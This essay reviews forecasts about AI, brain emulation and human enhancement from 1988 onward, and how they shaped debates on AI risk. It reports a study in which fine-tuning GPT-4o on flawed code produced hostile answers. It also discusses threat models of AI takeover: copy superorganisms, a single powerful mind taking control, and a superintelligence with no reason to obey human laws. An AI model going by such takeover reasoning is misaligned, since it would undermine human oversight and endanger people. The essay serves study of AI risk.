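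In 2023 Yudkowsky replied to a similar idea by pointing out that predicting what people write is not the same as thinking as they do. Someone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor it, which is much harder than multiplying. Human-like behavior in a model can also be fragile. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. It then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20 percent of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. This resembles the danger Yudkowsky saw in editing brains, though it is not evidence that brains would fail the same way.

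### Competition among copies

Even if each upload kept its values, the population's values might change, because some uploads would make many more copies of themselves than others. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favor "superorganisms", groups of copies willing to die for the group's goals.

Shulman's simplest example is a worker who saves a copy of herself when she is rested and concentrating well. Whenever a short job comes in, the computer starts a fresh duplicate of the saved copy and deletes it when the job is done. He thought this could multiply output several times for jobs of less than an hour. A group could also try different training methods or changes to the brain on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. An upload who wanted to go on living would refuse to take part. But when competition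 pushes wages down to the cost of running a computer, even a small advantage in productivity would let the superorganisms outbid her for the computer she needs.

People willing to live this way may already exist. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country. Training could strengthen this willingness. An upload who cared equally about two future copies of herself would want them to care about each other, so she would have a reason to train them to do so.

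Superorganisms could be dangerous to other powers because they are indifferent to individual deaths. Shulman imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90 percent of its own population in retaliation. For ordinary people, attacking would mean a 90 percent chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies, using computers built with resources it won in the war.

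Shulman also worried about changes to the copies themselves. If an alteration made uploads more productive but more likely to go insane or develop different values, a group that refused it might be unable to pay for its computers. Salamon made a related point using an essay by Nick Bostrom. If engineers could separate useful job skills from the rest of a personality, as Bostrom imagined, employers would have no reason to pay for a sense of humor.

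The AI route has this problem as well as the human route. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010), the abstract of an Oxford seminar, applies the argument to any intelligent software that people could copy cheaply. A designed AI might even be easier to strip down to its useful parts, because nobody would first have to find them in a tangled brain.

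Hanson gave a less alarming account in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for emulation). He expected most ems to be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people, and thought many would work briefly before ending or retiring. But he assumed that engineers could make only small changes to ems' minds, so ems would still love, joke and gossip. He expected their values to change much as human values did when hunters became farmers. Hanson and Shulman agreed that competition would decide which people were copied. The copies would depart further from human nature if someone learned to edit brains profitably, which progress in reading brains would eventually make more likely.

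Saved copies could also prevent drift. Shulman suggested testing an upload thoroughly, making as many copies as needed, and replacing each one after a short time, before experience could change its values. Rival countries could send joint inspection teams of such copies to enforce a treaty against dangerous experiments. But the method would work for any values. Shulman wrote that a government staffed by identical copies could protect a liberal constitution or create a permanent tyranny. He therefore wanted people to choose the first uploads carefully and test and cultivate them for benevolence.

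Shulman thought superorganisms made it easier for a single power to take control of the world. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treated this as another argument for Yudkowsky's belief that one powerful mind would soon rule, which Hanson had disputed for years. In 2009, Hanson had argued that it was more important for AIs to obey the law than to share human values. On that view, people could live beside uploads with strange values as they live beside strangers now. Chalmers replied that a much more powerful mind with different values would have little incentive to obey human laws.

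In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) thought emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and the changes more gradual. They also suggested, less confidently, scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, so that more emulations would exist at the start. That might also delay the editing that Salamon and Shulman feared.

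They thought much of the remaining risk depended on computer security. Emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their computing time, but much more destabilizing if thieves could easily take it. They tentatively favored open research, but warned that openness could make matters worse if computers were impossible to secure. Choosing the first uploads carefully would then offer little protection, because someone who stole a copy of a kind person could run, punish or edit it until it obeyed.

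## Which forecasts held up, and why

Eckersley and Sandberg wanted brain emulation to come early, but by late 2026 nobody had found a way to speed it up. Many of the dates in forecasts made between 1988 and 2000 have now passed, so we can check which routes moved as fast as their supporters expected.

### Scoring vague predictions

A forecast is easy to check if it names a clear result and a date. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range of 2005 to 2030.

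Ray Kurzweil's forecasts are harder to score. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he described 2009, 2019 and 2029 in the present tense. John Rennie complained in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, published in IEEE Spectrum, that most of the predictions had so many loopholes that they were almost impossible to prove wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, who studied the record of AI forecasts, split Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements and had 34 volunteers score them. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they rated 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false. Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had done better, with about as many right as wrong, according to *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). Kurzweil's own assessment was much more favorable. In 2010 he counted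 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct.

Some of this gap comes from how people read the predictions. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* asked whether "X is Y" means always, usually, or at least once. On the last reading, the prediction that blind people use retinal implants is true if a single blind person uses one. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told the volunteers to follow their intuition when the wording was ambiguous and to ignore how trivial a prediction was. "People will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true, so the scores do not measure how much foresight Kurzweil had.

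He wrote that by 2019 it would be "fully recognized" that the brain has many specialized regions, each with its own pattern of connections. This statement confused the volunteers most. More than 46 percent could not decide whether it was true, perhaps because scientists had recognized most of it long before 1999.

### The forecasts and their results

In the table, a forecast is "met" if it came true by its date, "late" if it came true afterwards, and "failed" if its date has passed and it has not come true. Where Kurzweil wrote that people use something, the forecast counts as true only if people ordinarily use it; one demonstration is not enough. Three of his forecasts come from *'Human' machines*, The Christian Science Monitor's 1999 review of his book.

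| Forecast | Due | State in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle (1989): automatic analysis of a cube of brain tissue 100 microns wide | About 1999 | Researchers have mapped a volume a thousand times larger, but people still correct the tracing | Late |
| Merkle (1989): analysis of a whole human brain for under $1 billion | 1999–2009 | The largest detailed map of human brain tissue covers about a cubic millimeter | Failed |
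| Kurzweil (1999): scientists have begun to reverse-engineer the brain by scanning it | 2009 | They had begun by then | Met |
| Kurzweil (1999): a telephone translates speech in the caller's own voice | About 2009 | Google began to offer this on a phone in 2025 | Late |
| Yudkowsky (2000): molecular nanotechnology | 2010 | Nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind | Failed |
| Yudkowsky (2000): adults with brains altered to make them more rational | 2015 | None known | Failed |
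| Kurzweil (1999): visual implants exist, but few blind people use them | 2019 | A few hundred people had received retinal implants by then | Met |
| Yudkowsky (2000): AI | 2020 | No AI redesigns itself to superhuman level without people | Failed as he defined it |
| Yudkowsky (2000): headbands that link mind and computer | 2020 | Headbands can read crude signals, but none extends thought | Failed |
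| Kurzweil (1999): equipment good enough to scan an entire human brain | 2020–2025 | No such equipment exists at the detail that uploading needs | Failed |
| Moravec (1998): cheap computers perform 100 trillion instructions a second | 2020s | A $2,000 graphics card does about 100 trillion simple calculations a second | Met |
| Kurzweil (1999): most people have implants that improve their senses or thinking | 2020s | Almost everyone with a brain implant has an illness or injury | Open |
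| Kurzweil (1999): perfected high-bandwidth links to the brain, with implants for memory and reasoning coming into use | 2029 | The best speech implant is slower than ordinary speech | Open |
| Vinge (1993): greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | AI surpasses people at many tasks but not at everything | Open |
| Yudkowsky (2000): people enhanced as children contribute to research | 2030 | None known | Open |
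| Yudkowsky (2000): uploading, then widespread uploading | 2040, 2060 | Nobody has fully emulated even a worm | Open |

Some of the open forecasts are unlikely to come true. Anyone who is at least 18 in 2030 was born by 2012, so Yudkowsky's enhanced researchers would have to be teenagers already.

Kurzweil's forecasts about implants held up for treatment but not for enhancement. In *The Web Within Us*, Kurzweil (1999) started from existing devices, including implants for Parkinson's disease and an electrode that let a paralyzed person communicate through a computer. He expected healthy people to use such implants in the 2020s. A device that replaces a lost ability is valuable even if it works less well than the original, but a healthy person gains nothing until the device works better than the ability they already have.

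Yudkowsky's date for AI is the hardest to score. He meant a machine that would bring about the full Singularity, which had not happened by 2020 or by late 2026. If AI only means a program that can hold a conversation, write software and pass professional exams, his date might be two or three years early. His dates assumed that progress would continue at the pace of 2000. Spending on AI later grew enormously and AI still missed the date, so he probably underestimated the difficulty.

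Vinge's forecast window runs until 2030, and in 2010 he said he still expected to be right. He had also said that if no Singularity was coming, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate its design. The clock speed of ordinary processors did stop rising quickly in about 2004, but manufacturers kept increasing total computing power by making chips do more calculations at once. This suited neural networks, which consist mostly of simple calculations that can run in parallel.

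### How close AI has come

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. If a system succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, its time horizon is four hours. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in three years takes about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

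METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours. Most are software tasks whose results a computer can check, and a system that fails half the time still needs someone to catch its mistakes. Even so, no measure of human intelligence has changed nearly as much in three years.

AI companies report that their systems now do much of the work of building new ones. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May. In a September post on the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) to have an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined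 tasks that would take a researcher a few days. People still choose what it works on.

An independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), was less favorable. It gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a success rate, but they suggest that writing the code for an experiment is easier to automate than judging what its results mean.

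Ramez Naam (September 2026) asks in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* why progress has not sped up more if AI is improving itself. He reads OpenAI's own results on real research tasks as flat. Epoch AI's broader index, which combines many AI tests, gives him some support. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. An intelligence explosion should make scores rise much faster, but so far the pace has barely increased.

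The steady line counts against the 1999 view that self-improvement would become explosive soon after an AI could do useful programming. It does not prove that AI contributes little, because AI's help may be making up for problems that are getting harder, or may take another year to appear in finished systems.

### The right order and the wrong method

The forecasts that AI would come first seem to have been right about which route would be ahead. AI has not yet produced a mind that surpasses people at everything, but it is closer than any other route.

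The forecasts were much less accurate about how people would build AI. In his plan, Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI would need a huge amount of brilliant coding and was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware." He thought the main talent required was the ability to persevere and write every feature the program needed. He expected to find that talent more among cognitive scientists and programmers than in academic AI, which he considered crippled by old ideas.

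Today's systems came from almost the opposite method, which is closer to what I. J. Good imagined in 1965 than to Yudkowsky's seed AI. Engineers build a large neural network, train it to predict enormous amounts of text, and then reward it for good answers. The training program is fairly short, and the system's abilities lie in billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. Academic researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on neural networks for decades, made many of the essential advances.

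The method also changes how a system improves itself. Yudkowsky expected an AI to understand its own code and rewrite it within hours or less. A modern AI can write better training software, but nobody, including the AI, fully understands the numbers inside its network. To improve it, developers usually have to train a new one, which can take months and use an entire data center.

Yudkowsky correctly chose programming as AI's natural first market. He wanted to sell AI as an unobtrusive programming tool rather than repeat the old promise that it would replace human experts. Companies now pay for such tools, and the money helps fund better models.

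### Tools that spread without making anyone superhuman

Vinge was right that people would adopt better tools without thinking of them as intelligence amplification. Portable computers and the internet spread as he hoped, and about six billion people were online by 2025. If every improvement in finding and sharing information counts as amplification, as Vinge suggested, amplification has been a great success.

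That standard is too easy to meet, because the prediction that mattered was that people and computers together would think in ways no unaided person could. No network of people and computers has clearly done this. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, human-AI teams usually did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The internet helped AI more directly. Vinge expected intelligence amplification and AI to benefit from each other's advances, and engineers later trained language models on the articles, arguments and computer code that people had shared with one another online.

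### The deadline that passed

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of nanotechnology. His plan gave 2010 as its date, but he wrote in it that the deadline increasingly looked like 2005. He was impressed that nanotechnology had reached *Time* and *Business Week*, that scientists had spelled "IBM" in xenon atoms, and that others had made chemical bonds by pushing molecules together. He also wanted the company Zyvex to know who he was before it made the breakthrough.

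Scientists have since built molecular motors, and Zyvex's successor sells a machine that can remove chosen atoms from a silicon surface. Neither is close to Drexler's machinery. Moving a few atoms was an achievement, but forecasters could learn little from it about how long it would take to build a factory out of atoms.

The war that Yudkowsky feared did not happen either, so people had more time than he thought. This removed his reason for rushing to build AI by 2010, but it did not speed up enhancement or uploading, and neither was ready first.

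### Why the routes moved at different speeds

Experiments on programs are usually much shorter than experiments on people. It takes about twenty years to learn how an edited embryo turns out as an adult. In that time, a programmer who runs one small experiment a day can run 7,300, each building on the last. A company can also copy an improved program to all its users overnight, whereas a surgeon has to put in each brain implant.

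Fast experiments alone are not enough for progress, however. Testing a single dose of a smart drug can take an afternoon per volunteer, yet researchers have found no drug that greatly improves a healthy brain.

AI also attracted far more money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Neuralink raised $650 million in its 2025 funding round, less than a thousandth as much. The gap is partly a result of AI's success, since investors spent far less before the systems worked. Money also doesn't guarantee success. The US government has spent more than $40 billion on its nanotechnology program since 2001. The program has supported useful research on materials and electronics, but not the machinery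 Drexler described.

Regulation slowed the human routes, often for good reasons. Neuralink was founded in 2016, but American regulators initially refused it permission to test its implant in people, and the first person did not receive one until January 2024. Two years later it had 21 trial participants. The United States does not require a license to train an AI model, and a company can release a new one to millions of people within weeks. But regulation does not explain why researchers have failed to emulate a worm, since the law hardly restricts research on worms and they have had a map of the worm's neurons for forty years.

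The worm is difficult because nobody knows enough about how its neurons work. The need for such knowledge is probably the most important difference between the routes. Merkle thought a deep understanding of natural brains might come to dominate AI design, and Kurzweil expected brain scans to supply designs for neural networks by 2019. Neuroscience did inspire the first artificial neural networks, but the engineers who built language models did not need a map of the brain. Training let them produce abilities they could not explain. Someone who wants to improve or copy a particular person's brain still has to understand it, because the result has to work with that brain or match it.

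AI has since helped make up for some of that missing knowledge. Neural networks trace neurons in brain scans and turn signals from speech implants into words, so the human routes now depend partly on AI, which has overtaken them.

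## How the expected order of arrival shaped arguments about AI risk

Between 2000 and 2014, people who worried about AI had to decide whether to oppose it, make it safer or speed up intelligence amplification, without knowing whether AI or amplification would come first. Their answers depended heavily on which one they expected.

### Why supporters of uploading should leave AI alone

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky extended the argument against slowing AI that he had made to den Otter. He doubted that it mattered whether an adult mind had started out as a human child or a young machine. But even if minds of human origin were significantly more likely to be nice, he thought it would be irrational to sabotage AI projects, because the fighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and a nanotechnological war more likely.

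The table uses invented probabilities to illustrate his method of weighing possible futures. The last column gives the average score for someone who values uploading at 100 points, AI at 50 and war at zero.

| Situation | AI first | Uploading first | War first | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sabotages anything | 30% | 5% | 65% | 20 |
| The two sides fight and both lose time | 20% | 4% | 76% | 14 |
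| Sabotage delays only AI | 20% | 8% | 72% | 18 |

In the Plan's version, shown in the second row, sabotage lowers uploading's own chance from 5 to 4 percent, so even someone who thought an AI Singularity was worthless would lose. This assumes that the AI supporters strike back or that the saboteurs neglect their own research. In the third row, neither happens, and AI's chance falls by ten percentage points while uploading's rises by three and war's by seven. Sabotage then benefits anyone who values AI less than three-tenths as much as uploading, including Den Otter, who refused to live at the mercy of any machine.

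The argument against sabotaging AI depends mainly on the risk of a nanotechnology war. Without that risk, anyone who even slightly preferred uploading would have a reason to delay AI. Suppose AI coming first is worth 50 points and uploading coming first is worth 100. If AI has an 80 percent chance of coming first and uploading has 20 percent, the expected score is 60. If sabotage changed the chances to 60 and 40 percent, the score would rise to 70. The advice against sabotage therefore rested on Yudkowsky's mistaken forecast that nanotechnology was about ten years away.

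### Designing a machine's goals because it would come first

If the first superhuman mind is a machine, it will not inherit a person's motives, so somebody has to choose its goals. Yudkowsky (2001) took on this problem in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He wrote that humanity's future would very probably fall into the hands of a self-modifying AI, because "self-modifying AI is the easiest path to transhumanity". He used the term "Friendly AI" for a machine that benefits people without harming them. Most of the document, which is nearly book-length, is about how to design one.

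The document's policy chapter compares Friendly AI with nanotechnology, computing power, unfriendly AI and public awareness, but not with human enhancement. In 1999, Yudkowsky had treated the order of the two routes as an open question, at least for the purpose of argument, but this document takes the order as a premise.

He still cared about the order of other developments. He wanted AI before nanotechnology, because safe AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. He also wanted Friendly AI soon after computers became fast enough for any AI, because faster computers make an AI easier to build but not obviously easier to make Friendly. He thought a project in 2001 would need researchers of great genius, who he hoped would also understand Friendliness. With enough computing power, any good programmer might be able to build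 an AI, and eventually someone might create one by accident. He thought humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects at that stage, but not among a hundred.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 that "we" should relinquish the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. If the United States and most other countries banned AI, he argued, computers would keep improving and bring it within reach of the countries that had refused the ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of a lone hacker in a basement. He wanted to see people get rid of nuclear weapons, as a test, before he would believe that anyone could stop computing worldwide.

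Yudkowsky also thought that people who advocated a ban would not plan for its failure, and so would not notice if they had only given the lead to someone careless. In one of his examples, frightened people choose between two courses. The first has a 5 percent chance of removing the danger completely and a 95 percent chance of leaving them with a 90 percent risk of catastrophe, which makes the overall risk 85.5 percent. The second carries a 20 percent risk. They may choose the first because it seems to offer a way out.

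He was almost as doubtful about regulation. He expected legislators to demand unbreakable rules like those in Asimov's stories, which he considered unworkable, and he did not see how an inspector could verify that a project had given its AI good motives.

Yudkowsky recommended "selective support", which means choosing a technology you favor and speeding up its development. A campaign for a ban achieves nothing until it wins enough political power, whereas each additional supporter of a research project helps a little. The same advice would work just as well for funding brain interfaces, but Yudkowsky applied it to AI because he expected AI to arrive first.

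The argument's weak point is that research on Friendly AI may also teach people how to build unfriendly AI. He expected safety to take less than a tenth of the programming effort of the rest of the AI, so a careful project would not fall far behind a careless one. But he took that figure from his own untested theory. The lone hacker he described has not appeared. In late 2026 the leading AI systems still came from companies with enormous data centers, which are much easier to find than a hacker in a basement.

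### The bird and the 747

Yudkowsky returned to human enhancement in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published in 2008. In a draft of that chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) considered someone nervous about AI who would like engineers to scan people into computers and slowly make them more intelligent before anyone builds an AI. Yudkowsky thought people should ask whether this could happen before asking whether it would be good, since they easily become attached to options they do not have.

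He gave several reasons for thinking it could not:

- An exact simulation has to reproduce every biological accident that affects thought, so it needs far more computing power than the brain's own useful work would require.
- If researchers can scan a brain well enough to run it, they will already have spent years studying detailed pictures of its circuits.
- To make the upload more intelligent, they have to understand how the brain produces intelligence, and to do it without driving the person mad.

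In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that somebody would have the computers and knowledge to build an AI long before anyone finished upgrading the human brain. He compared the upgrade to enlarging a living bird in stages until it was as big and as fast as a Boeing 747, without killing it or making it very uncomfortable. He thought it would be easier to build the 747, and that starting with a bird would not remove the need to understand flight.

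The comparison is persuasive about redesigning an upload but much less persuasive about copying one or running it faster, which is all Hanson's economy of uploads requires. But Yudkowsky's first two reasons still apply to copied or faster uploads.

The chapter assumes that engineers would build AI with what they learned from brain research, which is not how it happened. Elsewhere in it, Yudkowsky described something closer to what did happen. He feared that researchers, whom he compared to alchemists, would accumulate methods that worked without deeply understanding why, and would wrongly believe that the result was friendly. If people can build AI that way, the case for expecting it before enhancement is even stronger than he claimed. But its builders will then lack the understanding they need to carry out his plan for surviving it, which was to design its goals.

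Yudkowsky did not think modest enhancement would help much. The world already has people with an IQ of 140, so raising an average person to that level would add nothing new, and the same money might do more good if it went to them. Enhancing someone well beyond the human range would be useful but could also drive them insane, and an insane genius might build a dangerous AI. He granted that a good person starts with all the moral complexity that an AI's designers would have to supply. He still chose to work on AI, mainly because he did not expect powerful enhancement to arrive in time, and said he would be pleased to be wrong. He and Nate Soares later came to see more value in enhancement, and wrote in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* that smarter people could not match a superintelligence but might help humanity find a way out of the danger.

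### Changing the order on purpose

In 2002 Bostrom proposed a general policy on the order in which technologies arrive. He called it "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people. He assumed that if research continues, people will eventually develop every important technology that is possible. On that assumption, preventing a dangerous technology forever is unrealistic, but it may still be possible to develop protection first, such as a vaccine before a virus.

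In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon broadened this to "differential intellectual progress", because much of what would make AI safe, such as a mathematical proof that a program will keep its goals when it rewrites itself, is not a technology. They argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that an intelligence explosion would follow. They wanted research on AI safety to outpace research on AI's abilities, so that safe superhuman AI would exist before arbitrary superhuman AI. The important race in their argument was between these two kinds of research, rather than between people and machines as it had been in the 1990s.

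Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the human routes back as possible ways to win that race. He distinguished two kinds of risk. A state risk, such as an asteroid impact, grows with how long people are exposed to it. A step risk comes from making a transition, and going faster does not reduce it in proportion, just as running across a minefield at twice the speed does not halve the danger. He treated the arrival of superintelligence mainly as a step risk, so he thought preparation mattered most and a delay would help only if people used the time to prepare.

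#### Whether smarter people would make AI safer

One objection to enhancing researchers is that they would probably build AI sooner. Bostrom replied that they would also work faster on controlling it. If everything sped up equally, AI would arrive earlier but people would be just as prepared for it, and they would have spent less time at risk from asteroids.

He thought better thinking would probably help AI safety more than AI development. People solve most problems by trial and error, but nobody may get a second try at controlling a superintelligence, so safety depends more on foresight. Some of the work on AI also has to wait for faster hardware, and there is a limit to how much clever researchers can shorten that wait.

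Suppose that safety needs 30 years of thinking, while AI needs 10 years of thinking and another 10 of waiting for hardware. AI then arrives after 20 years, a decade before anyone can control it. If enhancement makes everyone think twice as fast, safety takes 15 years and AI takes 5 + 10 = 15, so they arrive together. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on safety work being mostly thinking. If researchers can learn to control advanced AI only by experimenting on it, they have to wait until it exists, and enhancement helps safety less. Much of today's safety research consists of experiments on existing models.

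The argument also assumes that enhanced people exist before AI does. A child selected as an embryo in 2014 would still have been at school in 2026.

#### Whether emulation should come first

Emulation appealed to Bostrom partly because people would understand roughly how an emulation behaved and because it might keep human motives. But he saw two serious problems with promoting it.

One objection to trying to develop whole brain emulation before AI was that the research might produce a brain-like AI instead. Engineers might learn enough about how the cortex learns to build a machine that learns the same way before anyone could copy a whole brain. Such an AI, which Bostrom called neuromorphic, would have neither the motives of a particular person nor a clean design that its makers understood. He thought it was probably more dangerous than an AI designed from first principles. A campaign to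 make emulation come first could therefore bring about the worst of the three outcomes.

The other problem was that the emulations, or the people who owned them, would eventually build a designed AI, so humanity would have to survive two transitions. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, and that the arrival of emulation carries a 15 percent risk. Even if emulated researchers could then reduce the risk from AI to 20 percent, the chance of surviving both transitions would be 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 percent, slightly worse than the 70 percent chance without emulation. They would have to reduce it below about 18 percent for developing emulation first to be safer.

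The answer changes for someone very pessimistic. If going straight to AI carries an 80 percent risk, emulated researchers need only reduce that to below about 76 percent to justify the same detour. These percentages are also invented, but they show why Bostrom concluded that putting emulation first should appeal mainly to people with little confidence in ordinary humans' ability to manage AI. He thought the AI transition would probably be safer after emulation, because emulated researchers could work quickly and would be closer to the AI in speed than biological people are. He was unsure whether this would make up for the added danger.

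His first worry mostly no longer applies now that powerful AI has been developed by another route, but his second still would if emulation somehow came before superintelligence.

### Hanson's doubts about a single sudden AI

Yudkowsky, and to a lesser extent Bostrom, argued that the first superintelligence was enormously important because it might be able to decide everything that followed. Hanson disputed this in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He understood Yudkowsky to mean that a weak, unnoticed program might become able to take over the world within weeks. If that is right, the AI's values are almost the only protection everyone else has.

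Hanson expected growth to be fast but widely shared. In a 2008 article he estimated that the human economy had doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years in the industrial era. If machine intelligence brought another jump of similar size, the economy might double every week to month. The earlier jumps had spread through trade and copying, without any single farm or factory taking over the world. He thought the same would happen with AI because, as he had argued in discussing Engelbart, progress needs more small insights than one team can produce. On this view it matters less which superhuman mind comes first, since many others would soon exist.

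In his reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon, Hanson argued that their fears had little to do with whether our descendants were artificial. Values change as technology does, and when change speeds up, people live to see younger generations who are more powerful and want different things. A world of enhanced children or emulations would have the same conflict. If so, amplifying human intelligence first would not avoid this conflict.

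This is a fair warning against assuming that a human origin settles the matter. But the size of the gap also matters, since parents have more influence over children who take twenty years to grow up than they would over a mind that outgrew them in a month. So far AI has developed more as Hanson expected, with several companies selling rival systems and none staying far ahead for long. Emulation, which he thought likely to come before other human-level AI, has lagged behind.

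## Proposals to halt AI and enhance people first

In the 1990s Yudkowsky told supporters of intelligence amplification that slowing AI would only make disaster more likely, but he now wants governments to stop AI development. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They call for an international halt and think the most promising use of the extra time is to make some people more intelligent.

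### Yudkowsky's reversal

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began as the Singularity Institute. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and in about 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue goals that are good for people. By late 2020 Soares thought that the institute's latest research program had largely failed. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities.

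Yudkowsky has lost two of his reasons for hurrying to build AI. He no longer believes that intelligence makes a mind good, and the nanotechnology war he feared did not happen. He still expects human enhancement to take longer than AI, but he now sees this as a reason to stop AI rather than build it.

He has also become much more pessimistic about the people who would have to make AI safe. A commenter on MIRI's update quoted a Twitter post in which he wrote that 30 to 50 years of hard work would not be enough for this civilization to solve alignment, because it cannot tell real work from bogus work, and added, "You'd need intelligence augmentation first." Another commenter replied that only ten or twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, so their failure is weak evidence that ordinary researchers cannot succeed.

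### What smarter researchers would do

Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment researchers to alchemists in *Why would making humans smarter help*, an essay on their book's website. An alchemist who believed he could turn lead into gold knew much less than a modern physicist who really can, but he could not tell that his knowledge was lacking. Such mistakes have rarely harmed scientists much, but a mistake about a superhuman AI could be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves.

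The historical evidence that greater intelligence would prevent self-deception is mixed. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, as proponents point out. But he spent much of his later life on an unsuccessful search for a unified theory, and Isaac Newton was a committed alchemist. Great intelligence has not prevented self-deception so far, so the plan depends on that changing at some level above Newton's.

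AI companies hope to have AI do this research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that the best scientists cannot would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They think enhanced people would be safer because such people would have ordinary human brains and motives, only somewhat improved.

They care more about the halt than about enhancement. They call enhancement's prospects very uncertain, want people to explore other options too, and offer to work with opponents of enhancement to shut down advanced AI development. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same site, they add that smarter people might help even without solving alignment, for example by designing better treaties. Smarter people might also speed up science and medicine enough that there would be less reason to take risks with AI.

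### Ways to produce them

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment before turning to enhancement, set a more ambitious target in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He wants many people to be seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, which would be an IQ of 205 if the scale were still meaningful at that level. About one person in a trillion would reach it by chance. He admitted that he made up the numbers in his table summarizing the methods, so his reasons are more useful than his estimates.

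The method he expects to work is choosing or editing the genes a child starts with. Existing polygenic scores explain more than a ninth of the variation in IQ, so they correlate with IQ at about √(1/9), or one-third. If a laboratory raised the score by 10 standard deviations, IQ should rise by a third as much:

10 × ⅓ = 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 IQ points.

That is less than half of his target. To gain seven standard deviations from the same amount of selection, the laboratory would need a score that explained about half of the variation (10 × √0.49 = 7). The calculation also assumes that genetic effects keep adding up at such extremes.

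Benson-Tilsen thinks that repeatedly selecting cells in a laboratory could raise the score this much in a few months for about $100,000, once researchers can make cultured cells divide the way cells do when forming eggs and sperm. The main obstacle is that an embryo needs the right chemical marks on its DNA to develop normally, and nobody fully understands how to restore them.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. The table gives the main methods he considered.

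| Method for adults | Intended effect | Progress so far | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing in the brain | Give brain cells variants associated with higher IQ | No known attempt to raise a person's intelligence | Editors are hard to deliver and damage DNA, and many genes have finished their work by adulthood |
| Electronic links within or between brains | Add fast connections between distant areas, or let two people share signals | Implants with fewer than 10,000 connections, mostly in patients | Links within a brain would probably need over a million connections, and electrodes kill more neurons than they record |
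| Transplanted neurons | Add at least 100 million neurons | Smaller experiments to treat brain damage | Nobody can grow high-quality neurons or reliably connect them in the right way |
| Signaling molecules | Restore childlike learning or activate more tissue for problem-solving | A hypothesis | Side effects are unknown, and adults may have permanently lost some connections |

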